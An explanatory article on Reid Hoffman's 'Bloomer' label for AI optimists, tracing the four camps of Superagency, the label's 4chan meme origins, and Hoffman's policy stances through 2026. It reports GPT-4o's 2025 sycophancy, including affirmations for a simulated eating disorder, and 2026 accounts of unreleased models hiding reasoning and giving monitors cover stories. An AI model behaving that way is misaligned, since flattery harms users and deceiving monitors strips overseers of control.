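# "Bloomer": Reid Hoffman's label for AI optimists who favour public deployment

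## What does "bloomer" mean, and where does the word come from?

In debates about artificial intelligence (AI), a Bloomer is an optimist who expects the technology to do great good and wants companies to release it widely, in steps, correcting each version based on how people use it. In *Superagency*, Hoffman and Beato (2025) divide the people who argue about AI into four groups: Doomers, who think advanced AI might destroy humanity; Gloomers, who worry chiefly about nearer harms such as job loss, disinformation and bias; Zoomers, who want to build AI as fast as possible with few limits; and Bloomers. Hoffman considers himself a Bloomer, and an interviewer for Fortune (2025) mentioned the word to him as his description of himself.

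Reid Hoffman co-founded the networking site LinkedIn, is a partner in the venture capital firm Greylock and sits on the board of Microsoft. He backed OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, early on, so he stands to gain from the future he recommends. His co-author, Greg Beato, is a journalist who has written for the *New York Times*, *Wired* and *Reason*, according to the programme notes for *Greg Beato on superagency, AI, and the cognitive industrial revolution* (2025), an episode of Hoffman's podcast, Possible. Their book came out on 28 January 2025.

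### What *Superagency* argues

The book's introduction, which Rufus Griscom reprinted in *What Could Possibly Go Right?* on the day of publication, begins with past fears about new technology. People in the fifteenth century warned that the printing press would spread heresy and misinformation. Critics of early cars complained that bachelors were saving up for a Model T instead of marrying. In 1961 *Time* reported that labour experts expected automation to increase the number of "permanently unemployed", but US unemployment was lower when the book appeared than in 1961.

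Hoffman and Beato grant that many people consider AI a different case, because it can imitate parts of human intelligence and may soon act on its own in ways that do not match human intentions. They reply mainly that AI would be hard to stop. Because groups compete, they argue, a ban works only if rivals cooperate, and the more powerful the technology, the harder that cooperation is to get. A country that only forbids the future it dislikes leaves others free to build the one they want. Hoffman and Beato would rather give billions of people hands-on access to AI and change course as problems appear. They call this "iterative deployment", a phrase borrowed from OpenAI.

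The history of printing is less comforting than the introduction makes it look. Two days after publication, Hoffman said in a public interview, the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Could Possibly Go Right with Our AI Future?* (2025), that nearly a century of religious war followed the arrival of printing. He added that the transition to a world with AI is the risk that worries him most. If so, the fifteenth-century alarmists whom the introduction calls "doom-mongers" were right about roughly the first hundred years of printing, though the optimists were right about what came later.

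"Superagency", the book's title, is its term for what happens when many people gain a new ability at once. Hoffman used the car to explain the idea to the Council on Foreign Relations. Owning a car lets a person travel further, which is ordinary agency, meaning more power to choose and act. A doctor who owns a car can also drive to a sick child who is unable to travel, so the child's family benefits from a car it does not own. Superagency is the sum of both effects across a whole society. In notes on *Superagency* dated November 2025, the writer Jorge Arango gives the smaller example of an author who uses AI to tidy a piece of writing, which benefits both the author and everyone who reads it. These examples count only the benefits of other people's new powers. A neighbour's car can also hit somebody, and whether superagency is a net gain depends on how often such harms occur and how quickly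 people learn to prevent them.

### The four camps

Arango's notes on *Superagency* list four camps as "key constituencies" in the public conversation about AI, whose policies range from outright prohibition to light constraint.

Doomers believe that, in the worst case, superintelligent machines (systems far more capable than people) might pursue aims at odds with ours and destroy humanity. Hoffman told the Council on Foreign Relations that doomers want to do everything possible to stop AI. When the moderator asked him to argue their side, he said that machines may come to think much faster than people, and so become much smarter and more capable. He added that humans, as the cleverest species so far, rearranged the world to suit themselves. A cleverer machine might do the same, with people in its way, or hostile people might direct it against others. Hoffman himself thought superintelligence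 might never arrive.

According to Arango, Gloomers think this talk of extinction distracts from closer and more certain harms: lost jobs, disinformation, and bias built into automated systems. The Kirkus Reviews review of *Superagency* reports that they favour official oversight. They therefore criticise both the industry and the Doomers.

Zoomers believe that the gains from AI will greatly exceed the risks. At the Council on Foreign Relations, Hoffman described their policy as building as much as possible, as fast as possible. In an interview with Quartz a little later, he compared the Zoomer to a "tech utopian", someone who thinks any new technology is good simply because it is new.

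Bloomers share the Zoomers' hopes but think people have to shape the technology as it develops. A passage Arango quotes from the book describes them as "not unconditionally opposed to government regulation". But they think the quickest way to make AI tools safer, fairer and more useful is to let many kinds of users, with different values and intentions, use them. They mainly want government to be patient, because companies need room to experiment before lawmakers settle on rules. Hoffman's example of how rules should be made is the seat belt. Regulators looked at what was happening on the roads, then imposed the requirement on a reluctant car industry.

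Zoomers believe that the gains from AI will exceed the risks, and Bloomers presumably do too. They disagree about method, particularly about whether anyone needs to steer AI's development.

### How the definitions shift

These definitions changed during the week the book came out. On 27 January 2025, the day before publication, Hoffman spoke at the Wharton business school, and Knowledge at Wharton, the school's magazine, reported that Gloomers see AI as "an inevitable march toward job loss and human displacement". Three days later, Hoffman himself said at the Council on Foreign Relations that Gloomers think AI is bound to come because so many companies, industries and countries are working on it, and that it will be bad. A summary of another Hoffman interview by Bankless, a media company that covers cryptocurrency, describes Gloomers as resigned to this.

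This Gloomer has a different outlook from the one in Arango's notes and the Kirkus review. Somebody who asks for official oversight presumably thinks it can change the outcome, which a fatalist would doubt. The change is hard to blame on careless reporters, because Hoffman described the fatalistic Gloomer in his own words two days after the book came out.

Quartz's *LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman on our AI future* changes the meaning of "Gloomer" further, describing Gloomers as people "stocking their bunkers just in case", which sounds more like a nervous Doomer than a critic of biased software. Hoffman's own answer in the interview doesn't mention Gloomers. He describes Doomers as people who fear either a Terminator-style robot or people who use AI for bad ends, including military use and "destruction of society through jobs". An economist who expects mass unemployment is therefore a Gloomer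 according to Arango's notes but a Doomer by Hoffman's description in Quartz. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to sort real people using the labels, since job loss is one of the most common worries about AI.

The meaning of "Bloomer" also varies. Knowledge at Wharton describes Bloomers as cautiously optimistic people who drive forward "while tapping the brakes", and Hoffman told Quartz that they are a bit less extreme than the people on either side. Both descriptions make the Bloomer a moderate who trades some speed for some safety. The passage Arango quotes contains the more unusual claim that wide access itself produces safety, in which case slowing down may do harm. One chapter of Hoffman and Beato's book is titled "Innovation Is Safety".

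At the Council on Foreign Relations, Hoffman leaned towards the stronger reading. He said he could already foresee a medical assistant on every smartphone that was better than today's average family doctor and cost under five dollars an hour to run. Whatever people suffer before it arrives, he said, "is all on us" for not having built it sooner. A Zoomer could make the same argument for acceleration. But he immediately added a call to be smart about risks, which fits the weaker reading of "Bloomer".

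Some retellings also arrange the camps along a line. The New York Academy of Sciences presents them as a spectrum with Doomers at one end, and Hoffman told Quartz that Doomers and Zoomers "bracket" the Bloomers. The definitions don't fit well on a single line, because Doomers and Gloomers disagree about which harms deserve attention, while Zoomers and Bloomers disagree about how to bring about benefits that both expect. A person can also consistently fear both extinction and biased hiring software, and it isn't obvious where on the line that person belongs.

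The consultancy McKinsey has since used the labels outside the policy debate. Its *From doom to zoom in AI* sorts employees into the same four types by how they feel about generative AI, the kind that produces text and images. An employee classed as a Gloomer may simply dislike the new software, without having an opinion about regulation or about what Doomers get wrong.

### The bloomer meme

Well before the book, "bloomer" was the name of a cartoon character. Since about 2009, people online have redrawn Wojak, a simple line drawing of a bald man, to represent different social types. In 2018, users of 4chan, a message board where most people post anonymously, were sharing Wojaks whose names rhymed with "boomer", slang for someone born in the years after the Second World War. The names usually included an age, as in the "30-Year-Old Boomer".

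The doomer meme appeared a few days before the bloomer. Know Your Meme, a website that documents internet jokes, traces it to a post of 16 September 2018 on /biz/, 4chan's business board. The character is a severely depressed, alcoholic 23-year-old with no hope of a better job. Other accounts place his first appearance on /r9k/, a board where many users write about loneliness, but Know Your Meme dates his appearance there to a day later. Within a day the meme had also spread to /pol/, the politics board, where users talked about their own depression under his picture and some posted antisemitic versions of him.

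On 21 September someone on /pol/ replied with "The 27 Year Old Bloomer", a smiling Wojak in a blue hoodie. The captions, reproduced by Know Your Meme, describe a man with unbreakable resolve who takes no drugs, looks forward to a wife and children, and no longer needs the headphones. He "chews up blackpills, spits out whitepills", slang for turning reasons for despair into reasons for hope. In a gentler, more widely circulated version, he accepts his limits, regards sadness as one emotion among others, and learns from his mistakes. Over the following months, YouTube videos showed him alongside the boomer, the zoomer and the doomer. "Zoomer" here has its everyday meaning, a member of Generation Z, and does not refer to the speed of AI development.

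The bloomer of the meme is someone who used to be, or easily could have been, a doomer. Know Your Meme describes him as a person who overcame depression and an unhealthy life by learning to accept himself. People on 4chan used the word this way about themselves, and one wrote in October 2018 of being on a path from doomer to bloomer. By May 2019 a version in which the recovery fails, the "Broken Bloomer", was circulating. He still supports his friends but no longer trusts them, and he pretends to be happy so that nobody will worry.

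Hoffman and Beato's Bloomer need never have despaired of anything. Their labels describe opinions about a technology and how to introduce it, so even a contented person can be a Doomer. The difference matters most for "doomer", which in the cartoon means a man with a gloom he would do well to get over, but in the book means someone making a prediction about what very capable machines might do. That prediction could be true whatever the person's mood.

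The two bloomers still have something in common. In one caption, the man in the blue hoodie "sees the better world he wants to build" laid over the dark one around him. Hoffman and Beato recommend much the same habit in the introduction to *Superagency*, where they write that the surest way to prevent a bad future is to steer toward a better one.

### Whether Hoffman and Beato took the names from the meme

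Neither author seems to have explained publicly where the four names came from. The nearest thing to an explanation is a remark Hoffman made at the Council on Foreign Relations. He said that people sometimes accuse him of name-calling when he says "doomers", but "this is how they call themselves". Most safety researchers do not call themselves doomers, but the remark suggests that he regarded at least one of the four names as already in use.

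The other labels could have come from ordinary English. "Doom and gloom" is a stock phrase, and Hoffman and Beato use it in the book's introduction to describe the fear of automation in the 1950s. "Bloom", for flourishing, and "zoom", for speed, are easy rhymes. Doomer, zoomer and bloomer all appear in the cartoons, so it would be a little surprising if neither Hoffman nor Beato had ever come across them, but that is a guess. Present evidence shows only a resemblance between the book's labels and the meme's.

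The use of "bloomer" for an AI optimist is older than the book. Chatrath, a leadership trainer writing in *The CEO Magazine*, sorted opinion about AI into "bloomers, gloomers and doomers". The column is undated but treats OpenAI's March 2023 release of GPT-4 as recent news. In the column, bloomers expect AI to follow the course of earlier industrial revolutions, with great disruption at first, then adjustments to powerful but flawed systems, and eventually unprecedented flourishing. Gloomers expect robots to take people's jobs, and doomers expect AI to run amok and ruin the world. Chatrath identifies as "a cautious bloomer". This is close to what Hoffman was saying two years later, including the comparison with steam power, although nothing shows that he or Beato had read the column.

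"Bloomer" is easy to confuse with "boomer", another name for AI optimists in 2023. In its account of that year's fight over the leadership of OpenAI, the Edinburgh Futures Institute's *Thinking Data & AI Ethics* gives "AI boomers" as a term for techno-optimists who wanted to bring about the benefits of AI faster. The moderator at the Council on Foreign Relations introduced Hoffman as a boomer, and Hoffman corrected him.

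Chatrath's list had only gloomers, doomers and bloomers, so bloomers were the most optimistic group. Hoffman and Beato also include Zoomers, who are more reckless optimists, which makes bloomers a middle group even though their opinion is much the same.

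## Why do bloomers think releasing AI widely makes it safer?

Hoffman and Beato's case for wide release starts from a view of how people and technology behave. In the introduction that Griscom reprinted, their reasoning runs roughly as follows:

1. People will build whatever they are able to build. Hoffman and Beato take this from thousands of years of experience, and think *Homo techne* would suit our species at least as well as *Homo sapiens*.
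2. Agreements to stop are hard to reach, and harder still for powerful technologies.
3. Nobody can predict the results. Optimists get the future wrong as well as pessimists: the flying cars of the cartoon *The Jetsons* have not arrived either.
4. Experts and regulators therefore cannot design the future in advance. It makes more sense to release AI in steps, watch what happens and change course.

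Bloomers also argue that wide access gives the public a say, because people keep control over their lives only by taking part in how the technology develops. Hoffman and Beato conclude that the possibility of AI one day replacing people entirely is a reason to get involved sooner rather than to slow down.

These steps don't fully support the conclusion. Even if somebody is bound to build a system, a company could build and study it privately without offering it to everyone. And if nobody can predict the results, the harms could be too large to correct. The argument also has to assume that mistakes show up soon after release and that people can then undo them.

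### Where the idea came from

OpenAI drew its early evidence for releasing in steps from GPT-3, a language model it opened to outside developers in June 2020. According to OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022), staff had prepared mainly for dangers such as political disinformation, and had limited the length of the model's output to make propaganda harder to produce. They then stopped hundreds of people and groups from misusing GPT-3, often in ways OpenAI had not expected or had thought would be rare. Some wrote spam for dubious medical products, and others role-played racist fantasies. A pilot study found that the length limits had little effect on rule violations. OpenAI came to suspect that short posts drawing attention to misleading material might be the greater danger.

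This is good evidence that forecasts of misuse go wrong. But OpenAI learned these lessons from a fairly narrow release. It began with a private trial, reviewed what developers wanted to build and capped how much they could use the model. It ended the waiting list only after becoming more confident that it could detect misuse. The experience supports releasing AI in steps more than giving billions of people access quickly.

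OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* gives a more theoretical defence. The company once expected artificial general intelligence, meaning AI able to do roughly any task a person can, to arrive in a sudden jump. On that view, it made sense to treat even weak systems with great caution, as practice for the jump. OpenAI says this is why it at first withheld GPT-2, the predecessor of GPT-3. It now expects a series of gradually more useful systems, and thinks the best way to prepare for the next one is to learn from the current one.

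Miles Brundage, who worked on the release of GPT-2 and co-wrote the 2022 post, has disputed this history. Brundage argues that GPT-2 warranted caution at the time and that this caution was fully consistent with iterative deployment. If so, iterative deployment can include withholding a model for a while.

The assumption of gradual progress matters because lessons from a weak model help with a stronger one only if the two fail in similar ways. OpenAI itself warns that insights from earlier models are useful "but not definitive" for later ones.

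### How users are supposed to steer

Hoffman explained the feedback process in a January 2025 TechCrunch interview, *Why Reid Hoffman feels optimistic about our AI future*. Companies see whether people use a product, stop using it or use it only in certain ways. They also read the praise and complaints that people post online and journalists print. Users don't have to vote or fill in a form to give this feedback. Because companies compete, OpenAI and Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, each have a reason to notice what the other's customers like and dislike.

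Hoffman also told TechCrunch that he favours "intelligent regulation". For a few grave dangers, such as terrorism and cybercrime, he wants rules that narrowly target the bad outcome and leave people free to do everything else. He thinks anyone with a different worry should state it as something measurable and start measuring, so that people can discuss what to do if the number rises alarmingly.

That advice is sensible where a good measure exists, but in 2022 OpenAI reported that existing tests often failed to reflect the misuse it was seeing, and that its own studies of social impact had often raised more questions than they answered. Regulators who wait for a measurement will act late on any harm that is hard to measure. Hoffman's approach also leaves the burden of proof with people who are worried, although the company usually has the data.

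### The flattering chatbot of April 2025

OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then a model behind ChatGPT, is a well-documented case of a company releasing a fault and correcting it. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. Staff watched usage and feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday they could see that the model was not behaving as they wanted. Late that night they changed its system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before a conversation, to limit the damage. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. The episode lasted about five days. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

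The updated model was sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. When one user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations celebrating hunger pangs and dizziness, ChatGPT supplied them, according to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, which takes the example from Bloomberg.

OpenAI had tested the update before release. Its automated tests generally looked good, but none of the ones it used to decide on launches measured sycophancy. A small number of users tried the update and seemed to like it, but some expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI sided with the users, which it later called the wrong decision.

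Bloomers can fairly count the episode in their favour, because public use exposed a fault that testing had missed and OpenAI removed it within days. The company then began adding sycophancy tests to its launch process. It also promised to block a launch over faults such as deception or unreliability, even when trials with users went well.

But feedback from users had also helped cause the problem. The update added thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a training signal, and OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened the signal that had limited flattery. People sometimes give higher ratings to a chatbot that agrees with them. Hoffman treats both enthusiasm and complaints as ways of steering AI, but here they conflicted, and OpenAI had to decide which to trust.

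The quick repair also depended on OpenAI running the model on its own computers, where it could replace one version with another. Some companies instead publish a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, so that anyone can download and run the model. These companies cannot recall the copies people have downloaded.

### Harms that feedback may miss

Flattery was relatively easy to correct because so many people could see it. TechCrunch's interviewer asked Hoffman about a harder case, in which someone stops using ChatGPT because they object to something about it, but it has so many users that nobody notices. Hoffman accepted that companies will not satisfy everyone. Some people might want no car to go faster than 20 miles per hour, he said, and his answer to them was "it's nice that you think that". Companies respond to their users as a whole, so an objection has more influence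 when more people share it.

This is a reasonable way to settle differences of taste, but it works less well for rare, serious harms. Suppose a flaw badly hurt one in every 10,000 of ChatGPT's 500 million weekly users. Those 50,000 people's complaints would still be a tiny share of the feedback. They could switch to a competitor, but a competitor would gain little by trying to attract so small a group. The press, which Hoffman includes in his account of feedback, probably protects them better, because a reporter needs only one striking example.

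The interviewer also asked about harms that users cannot see. Hoffman replied that people worry about AI taking over their decisions, then try ChatGPT and don't find that happening. If very few people experience the loss, he said, that counts somewhat against the worry. This doesn't answer the question, because someone who slowly comes to depend on a chatbot's judgement may feel well served throughout, just as the trial users of GPT-4o liked the flattering version. Other harms fall on people who don't use the product. OpenAI's 2022 post gives the example of fully automated copywriting, which can benefit the person producing the text but worsen the information available to everyone else.

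Hoffman's argument about measurement is a better reply. Researchers can study dependence on chatbots properly only when people are using them, and wide release gives researchers many users to study. That research still needs funding, and companies have to share the data.

Irreversible harms are a more serious difficulty, because people would learn from them too late. OpenAI accepts that the possible failures of AI extend to "irrecoverable loss of human thriving". Its best defence is again gradual progress. If abilities grow in small steps, a model should show a dangerous tendency while it is still too weak to do lasting damage.

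Even so, OpenAI checks for the worst risks before release. It tests whether a potential frontier model, one of the most capable in existence, could help cause severe harm through cyberattacks or biological weapons, and it has said that it may restrict a risky model to trusted users. Its account of the GPT-4o update describes public use as a way to find subtler problems, such as changes in tone. Protection against the gravest harms therefore comes from testing and restriction before release, and wide access contributes much less. Hoffman also acknowledges such harms. In September 2026, he wrote in *AI for All Americans* (Hoffman, 2026) that there is "genuine existential risk", meaning a risk that humanity is destroyed or permanently loses control of its future.

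### What happened with seat belts

Hoffman often compares AI with cars. He told TechCrunch that today's cars can go faster than the first ones partly because of better brakes, airbags, bumpers and seat belts, so innovation "actually leads to safety".

Engineers did invent these things, but American carmakers were slow to adopt some of them. In *Unsafe at Any Speed* (1965), the campaigner Ralph Nader accused the industry of knowing that seat belts, collapsible steering columns and padded dashboards were cheap and effective, and of doing nothing, according to The Long and Short's *What Ralph Nader taught us about car safety*. Car crashes were then the fourth most common cause of death in the United States. Some buyers did want seat belts, and by 1963 demand had grown enough that Congress, fearing badly made belts, ordered minimum standards. Still, half a century of feedback from driving had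 not been enough to put belts in every car.

Congress then passed a vehicle safety law, and a 1967 regulation required seat belts, according to the Center for Public Health Law's *The Seat-Belt Story* (2001). By 1972 regulators had realised that people were not wearing them. They told carmakers to provide airbags or automatic belts by 1975. Until then, carmakers had to fit either automatic belts or an interlock, a device that stopped the car from starting until the driver buckled up. Carmakers chose the interlock. Drivers hated it, and in 1974 Congress banned regulators from requiring it. Most drivers changed their habits only after later laws made wearing a belt compulsory.

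Part of this history fits the Bloomer argument well. Regulators iterated by making a rule, watching how people behaved and revising it. GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Agile Regulation for Auto Safety and Innovation* (2022) argues that American car regulation can support both safety and innovation. But Hoffman's own seat-belt example implies that the law was a necessary part of making cars safer, and if so, "innovation is safety" is at best half of the lesson. The interlock is also awkward for Bloomers because the public used its say to get a safety device removed.

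A car crash is also obvious at once and hurts only the people nearby. Society could spend decades learning from crashes, though a terrible number of people died in that time. It might not have that long to learn from a mistake with a very capable AI system.

### When companies hold back their strongest models

By November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both had models far more powerful than those they had released, according to *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), which drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with the companies' internal debates. Many employees no longer believed the companies could release these models safely. In internal tests, the models had been difficult or even impossible to control. The most advanced had sometimes hidden their reasoning or given their monitors a cover story. Some insiders thought the problem was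 fixable, while others wanted to stop training new models altogether.

Six days later Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay on slowing down, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He argues that the danger from AI depends heavily on the choices of the people who build it, including whether they are willing to hold a model back when something looks wrong. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that Anthropic has paused model launches and delayed its next model's pretraining, the first main stage of training, by at least six weeks. After training any model that advances the frontier, the company will also wait 14 days before using it for research into more capable successors.

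Amodei shares several of Hoffman and Beato's premises. He expects enormous benefits from AI, and he thinks stopping its development is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build it first. Yet he concludes that companies should slow down. In an earlier essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued that work on preventing harm needs time to keep up with what the models can do. Someone can therefore accept that AI is inevitable and still reject the advice to release it widely.

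If one company withholds a model, a rival may release a similar one within a year. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei's estimate that leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. His estimate supports Hoffman and Beato's doubts about coordination, though a few months could still be enough to fix a particular fault.

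While a company keeps a model internal, the public cannot give feedback by refusing it, complaining about its answers or switching to a competitor. The company can still learn from its own staff's use. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that limited internal use of a model revealed failures the company's tests had missed, and that the company paused access and improved the safeguards before restoring it. OpenAI calls this iterative deployment too, but the public had no part in it. Anthropic has begun giving embedded evaluators access similar to employees' access. These evaluators can find faults, but a small group of specialists is a poor substitute for the many kinds of users, with different values, whom Hoffman and Beato rely on.

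A Bloomer could reply that holding a model back is a correction too. Hoffman and Beato recommend iterative deployment partly because it makes it easier to change pace, or even strategy, in response to new evidence, and alarming internal test results are new evidence. That is a fair reading of the book, although the companies see most of the evidence and decide for themselves whether to hold a model back.

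A model kept inside a company can still harm people outside it, who have had no chance to try it, reject it or complain about it. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". According to Mills, unreleased models were responsible for some of the industry's most shocking safety incidents, including a hack of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models.

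## Do bloomers differ from zoomers in practice?

Hoffman opposes pauses, wants faster progress and counts delay as a harm in itself. Zoomers think all of that too, so a sceptic could say that Bloomers differ only in mentioning the risks before they recommend the same thing. Hoffman came close to conceding this at the CogX Festival in London in September 2023, when he agreed that he was an "accelerationist", according to *LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman dismisses calls to halt AI development as ‘foolish’* (Prakash, 2023).

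If Bloomers and Zoomers differ in practice, Hoffman should have accepted at least one delay or rule that a Zoomer would refuse. He has taken sides in enough disputes since 2023 to check this, although the earliest came before he called himself a "Bloomer".

### The 2023 pause letter

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of powerful technologies, asked AI companies in an open letter to pause work for six months on anything more advanced than GPT-4. Elon Musk, Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak and more than 1,000 others signed it, according to Axios' *The great AI "pause" that wasn't* (2023). Under the proposal, companies and independent experts would use the pause to write shared safety rules. A Doomer would have signed the letter or asked for a longer pause, while a Zoomer would have refused to sign. Hoffman did not sign, and at CogX he called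 the idea "foolish" and "anti-humanist".

Hoffman argued that bad actors would ignore a pause and leave the good ones behind, according to City AM's *Linkedin founder slams efforts to rein in AI as ‘anti-humanist’*. He told the CogX audience that a halt would hold back other fields that could benefit from AI, and that larger models could be more sophisticated and therefore safer. He also complained to Axios that the people behind the letter were "virtue signaling", as if only they cared about humanity, and that this damaged their credibility with the developers they needed to persuade.

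The point about bad actors is the strongest of these, though its strength depends on how far behind the bad actors were. Anthony Aguirre, who organised the letter, partly answered it by telling Axios that China already made companies get approval before releasing products such as chatbots, which he said proved that governments could slow releases if they wanted to. The claim that larger models are safer is much weaker, because a more capable model may follow instructions better but also be more useful to a criminal. Hoffman took the Zoomer position in this dispute, and most of his reasons were ones a Zoomer would give.

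He made a similar argument that December, telling a conference that people should pay attention to the risks but that "the real important thing is to not fumble the future". Society would still be without cars, he said, if it had considered only crashes and injuries, Fortune (2023) reported. That is a fair reply to somebody who wants to ban AI, but the letter's signatories had asked for a six-month pause, and a six-month delay in the early car industry would not have left society without cars today.

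### California's bill and competition with China

California's SB 1047 would have been a good test of whether Bloomers differ from Zoomers, but Hoffman does not seem to have taken a public position on it. The 2024 bill would have placed safety duties on companies that develop the largest AI models. Doomers generally wanted such a law and Zoomers did not. Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed the bill, while Anthropic and Musk gave it cautious support, according to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024). Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, objecting that it applied strict standards even to basic functions if a large system performed them. Hoffman's general support for "intelligent regulation" doesn't show which side he would have taken, since Newsom also said he wanted to protect the public from real threats.

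In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that seemed to rival one of OpenAI's best. A Zoomer would have taken this as a reason to build faster, while a Doomer would have worried about the race itself and sought an agreement with China. Hoffman sided with the Zoomer. He said in an interview for *Reid Hoffman’s new book touts humanity’s ‘superagency’ over AI* (Goldman, 2025) that DeepSeek showed why it was "crucial for America to continue to be at the forefront of AI development".

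Hoffman was more cautious about DeepSeek's decision to let anyone download its model. He said this was good for research, but he worried that rogue states, terrorists or criminals might easily retrain the model, and he noted that nobody yet had the test data to tell whether they could. Many Zoomers see open release as simply good. Hoffman was more concerned about the risks but did not propose a restriction, so his disagreement with them did not extend to policy.

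Goldman also asked him whether humanity could decide how much pain to accept from AI. He replied that he had never seen a society make such a decision. He said people have a right to build and offer products, others have a right to adopt them, and "the market can choose" outside harder cases such as cigarettes and opioids. A Zoomer would readily agree with this position, which gives the public rather little influence over AI's direction.

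Hoffman does support some public action. In February 2025, he and nine other technology executives and investors signed a letter asking governments for public data sets and incentives to develop small AI models (Kahn, 2025, *LinkedIn cofounder Reid Hoffman, Hugging Face CEO Clement Delangue sign open letter*). But a Zoomer could also support government help in building AI.

### Two quarrels over Anthropic

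Hoffman's first clear break with people who resemble Zoomers came in October 2025. David Sacks, then the White House's chief adviser on AI, attacked Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark on X. He accused the company of "regulatory capture" by spreading fear to get rules that would suit it and hurt smaller rivals. Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, called the accusation a convenient line for accelerationists. Sacks also argued that separate state laws would slow American companies in their race with China.

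Hoffman called Anthropic "one of the good guys". He wrote that Anthropic, Microsoft, Google and OpenAI were trying to release AI thoughtfully and safely. He added that some other labs clearly disregarded safety, citing "bots that sometimes go full-fascist". Nolan (2025) notes in *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration* that Hoffman left Musk's company xAI off his list of responsible labs.

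A Zoomer would have backed Sacks. A Doomer might have defended Anthropic's support for regulation but objected that the company was also racing to build dangerous systems. Hoffman's defence of Anthropic is evidence that he judges companies by how carefully they release AI. It is weaker evidence of his views on AI laws, because praising Anthropic's conduct doesn't commit him to its policy positions. The company had opposed a federal proposal to block state AI regulation for ten years, and it was the only major lab to back SB 53, a 2025 California law that requires more openness from leading developers. Politics may also have played a part in Hoffman's defence. He is a large donor to the Democrats, and Sacks replied by calling him the leading funder of "lawfare and dirty tricks" against President Trump.

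The government went further in June 2026, when an export control order suspended all foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, Fable and Mythos. The order came after the head of Amazon warned about a jailbreak, a way to bypass the safeguards, in Fable 5. Hoffman acknowledged that there might be a legitimate security reason, but he called the government's approach "autocratic willy-nilly" and suggested that officials were hitting a company they already disliked "with a stick" (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Reid Hoffman says SpaceX is 'not an AI company'*).

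The camps are hard to apply in this case. An administration that had argued for speed restricted the models, and a Zoomer outside government would have wanted the order lifted. A Doomer might have welcomed the restriction but wished it applied to OpenAI too. Hoffman objected to the lack of any principle or predictability, and both someone who wants sensible rules and someone who wants few rules would make that objection to this order.

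### "AI for All Americans"

On 12 September 2026, Amodei called for slower development of the most powerful models. Altman, who runs OpenAI, and Musk supported him. Trump said he might accept some limits, though he thought the risks were exaggerated. Four days later, Hoffman published "AI for All Americans", his fullest statement on the subject since *Superagency*.

The essay starts with the public's distrust, which Hoffman thinks is reasonable. Many Americans struggle to pay for petrol, electricity and medical care, and parents have watched social media harm their children. Technology leaders have warned of huge job losses within a few years. Researchers have resigned from OpenAI and Anthropic because they feared their employers were mishandling the risk of human extinction. Hoffman argues that people who give such warnings about their own product cannot ask the public to welcome it on faith.

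Hoffman then calls existential risk both genuine and "genuinely complicated". Amodei had proposed a slower pace, independent evaluators inside companies, and coordination of governments' safety requirements. Hoffman calls the plan a serious attempt to combine technological leadership with safety, and Altman's agreement another step in the right direction.

Hoffman applauded a deliberate slowdown of the most advanced models, and a Zoomer would have rejected it. This is the best evidence that Bloomers and Zoomers can differ about what to do. His support is also a big change from his view in 2023, when he thought development should speed up.

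Hoffman's two positions are partly consistent. In 2023 outsiders asked every lab to stop at once, and he thought it absurd to expect a letter to achieve that. In 2026 the heads of leading companies offered to slow down themselves, with evaluators to check on them. But his old objection about bad actors applies to a slowdown as well as a pause, and he doesn't explain in the essay why it now counts for less.

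His main criticism of the pacing proposals is that they leave out how the gains from AI will reach ordinary people. If companies and governments can negotiate the conditions for safe progress, he argues, they can also negotiate who benefits from it. He wants the country to pursue broad prosperity and American leadership together while keeping people safe, which he calls a "dual mandate". He thinks decisions over the next 36 months will determine which people and countries win or lose.

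Hoffman blames two "polarized camps" for the poor state of the debate. He says extreme accelerationists believe that speed brings safety and that America must accept the risks and downsides of moving fast, while extreme decelerationists want to stop all development until people understand what they are building. These are roughly the Zoomers and the Doomers, but the essay has no camp for the Gloomers, whose worries about jobs and household costs Hoffman now largely shares.

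Hoffman thinks a moratorium would fail, whereas his complaint about acceleration is mostly that it is unfair. A moratorium, he writes, would need unrealistic global cooperation and would hand power to hostile countries such as China. He says accelerationists rarely offer to bear the losses themselves and have little to offer a worker who loses a job in 2027. He doesn't press them on extinction, although he has just called that risk genuine. He also attributes to them the view that speed is safety, which is close to what he told the CogX audience about larger models.

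Hoffman uses data centres, the large buildings full of computers that run AI, as an example. Accelerationists want to build them everywhere at once and treat local objections as obstruction. Decelerationists want moratoria, which he thinks give up tax revenue and jobs and only move the computers elsewhere. Hoffman says the people who will live beside a data centre should decide whether a company may build it, and local governments should negotiate the terms in public. He thinks people are right to refuse if a company wants a thirty-year tax break, secrecy and new power lines at residents' expense.

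That would give residents a veto that no Zoomer would grant. It also differs from what Hoffman said that spring. In April 2026 he said that rising electricity costs had "no correlation" with data centres, according to Semafor's *Reid Hoffman says AI is going to be blamed* (2026). In September he wrote that data centres had raised costs by 20% in places like New Jersey, and criticised accelerationists for denying it. He may have meant national prices in April and local ones in September, but his April statement was much like the denials he later criticised.

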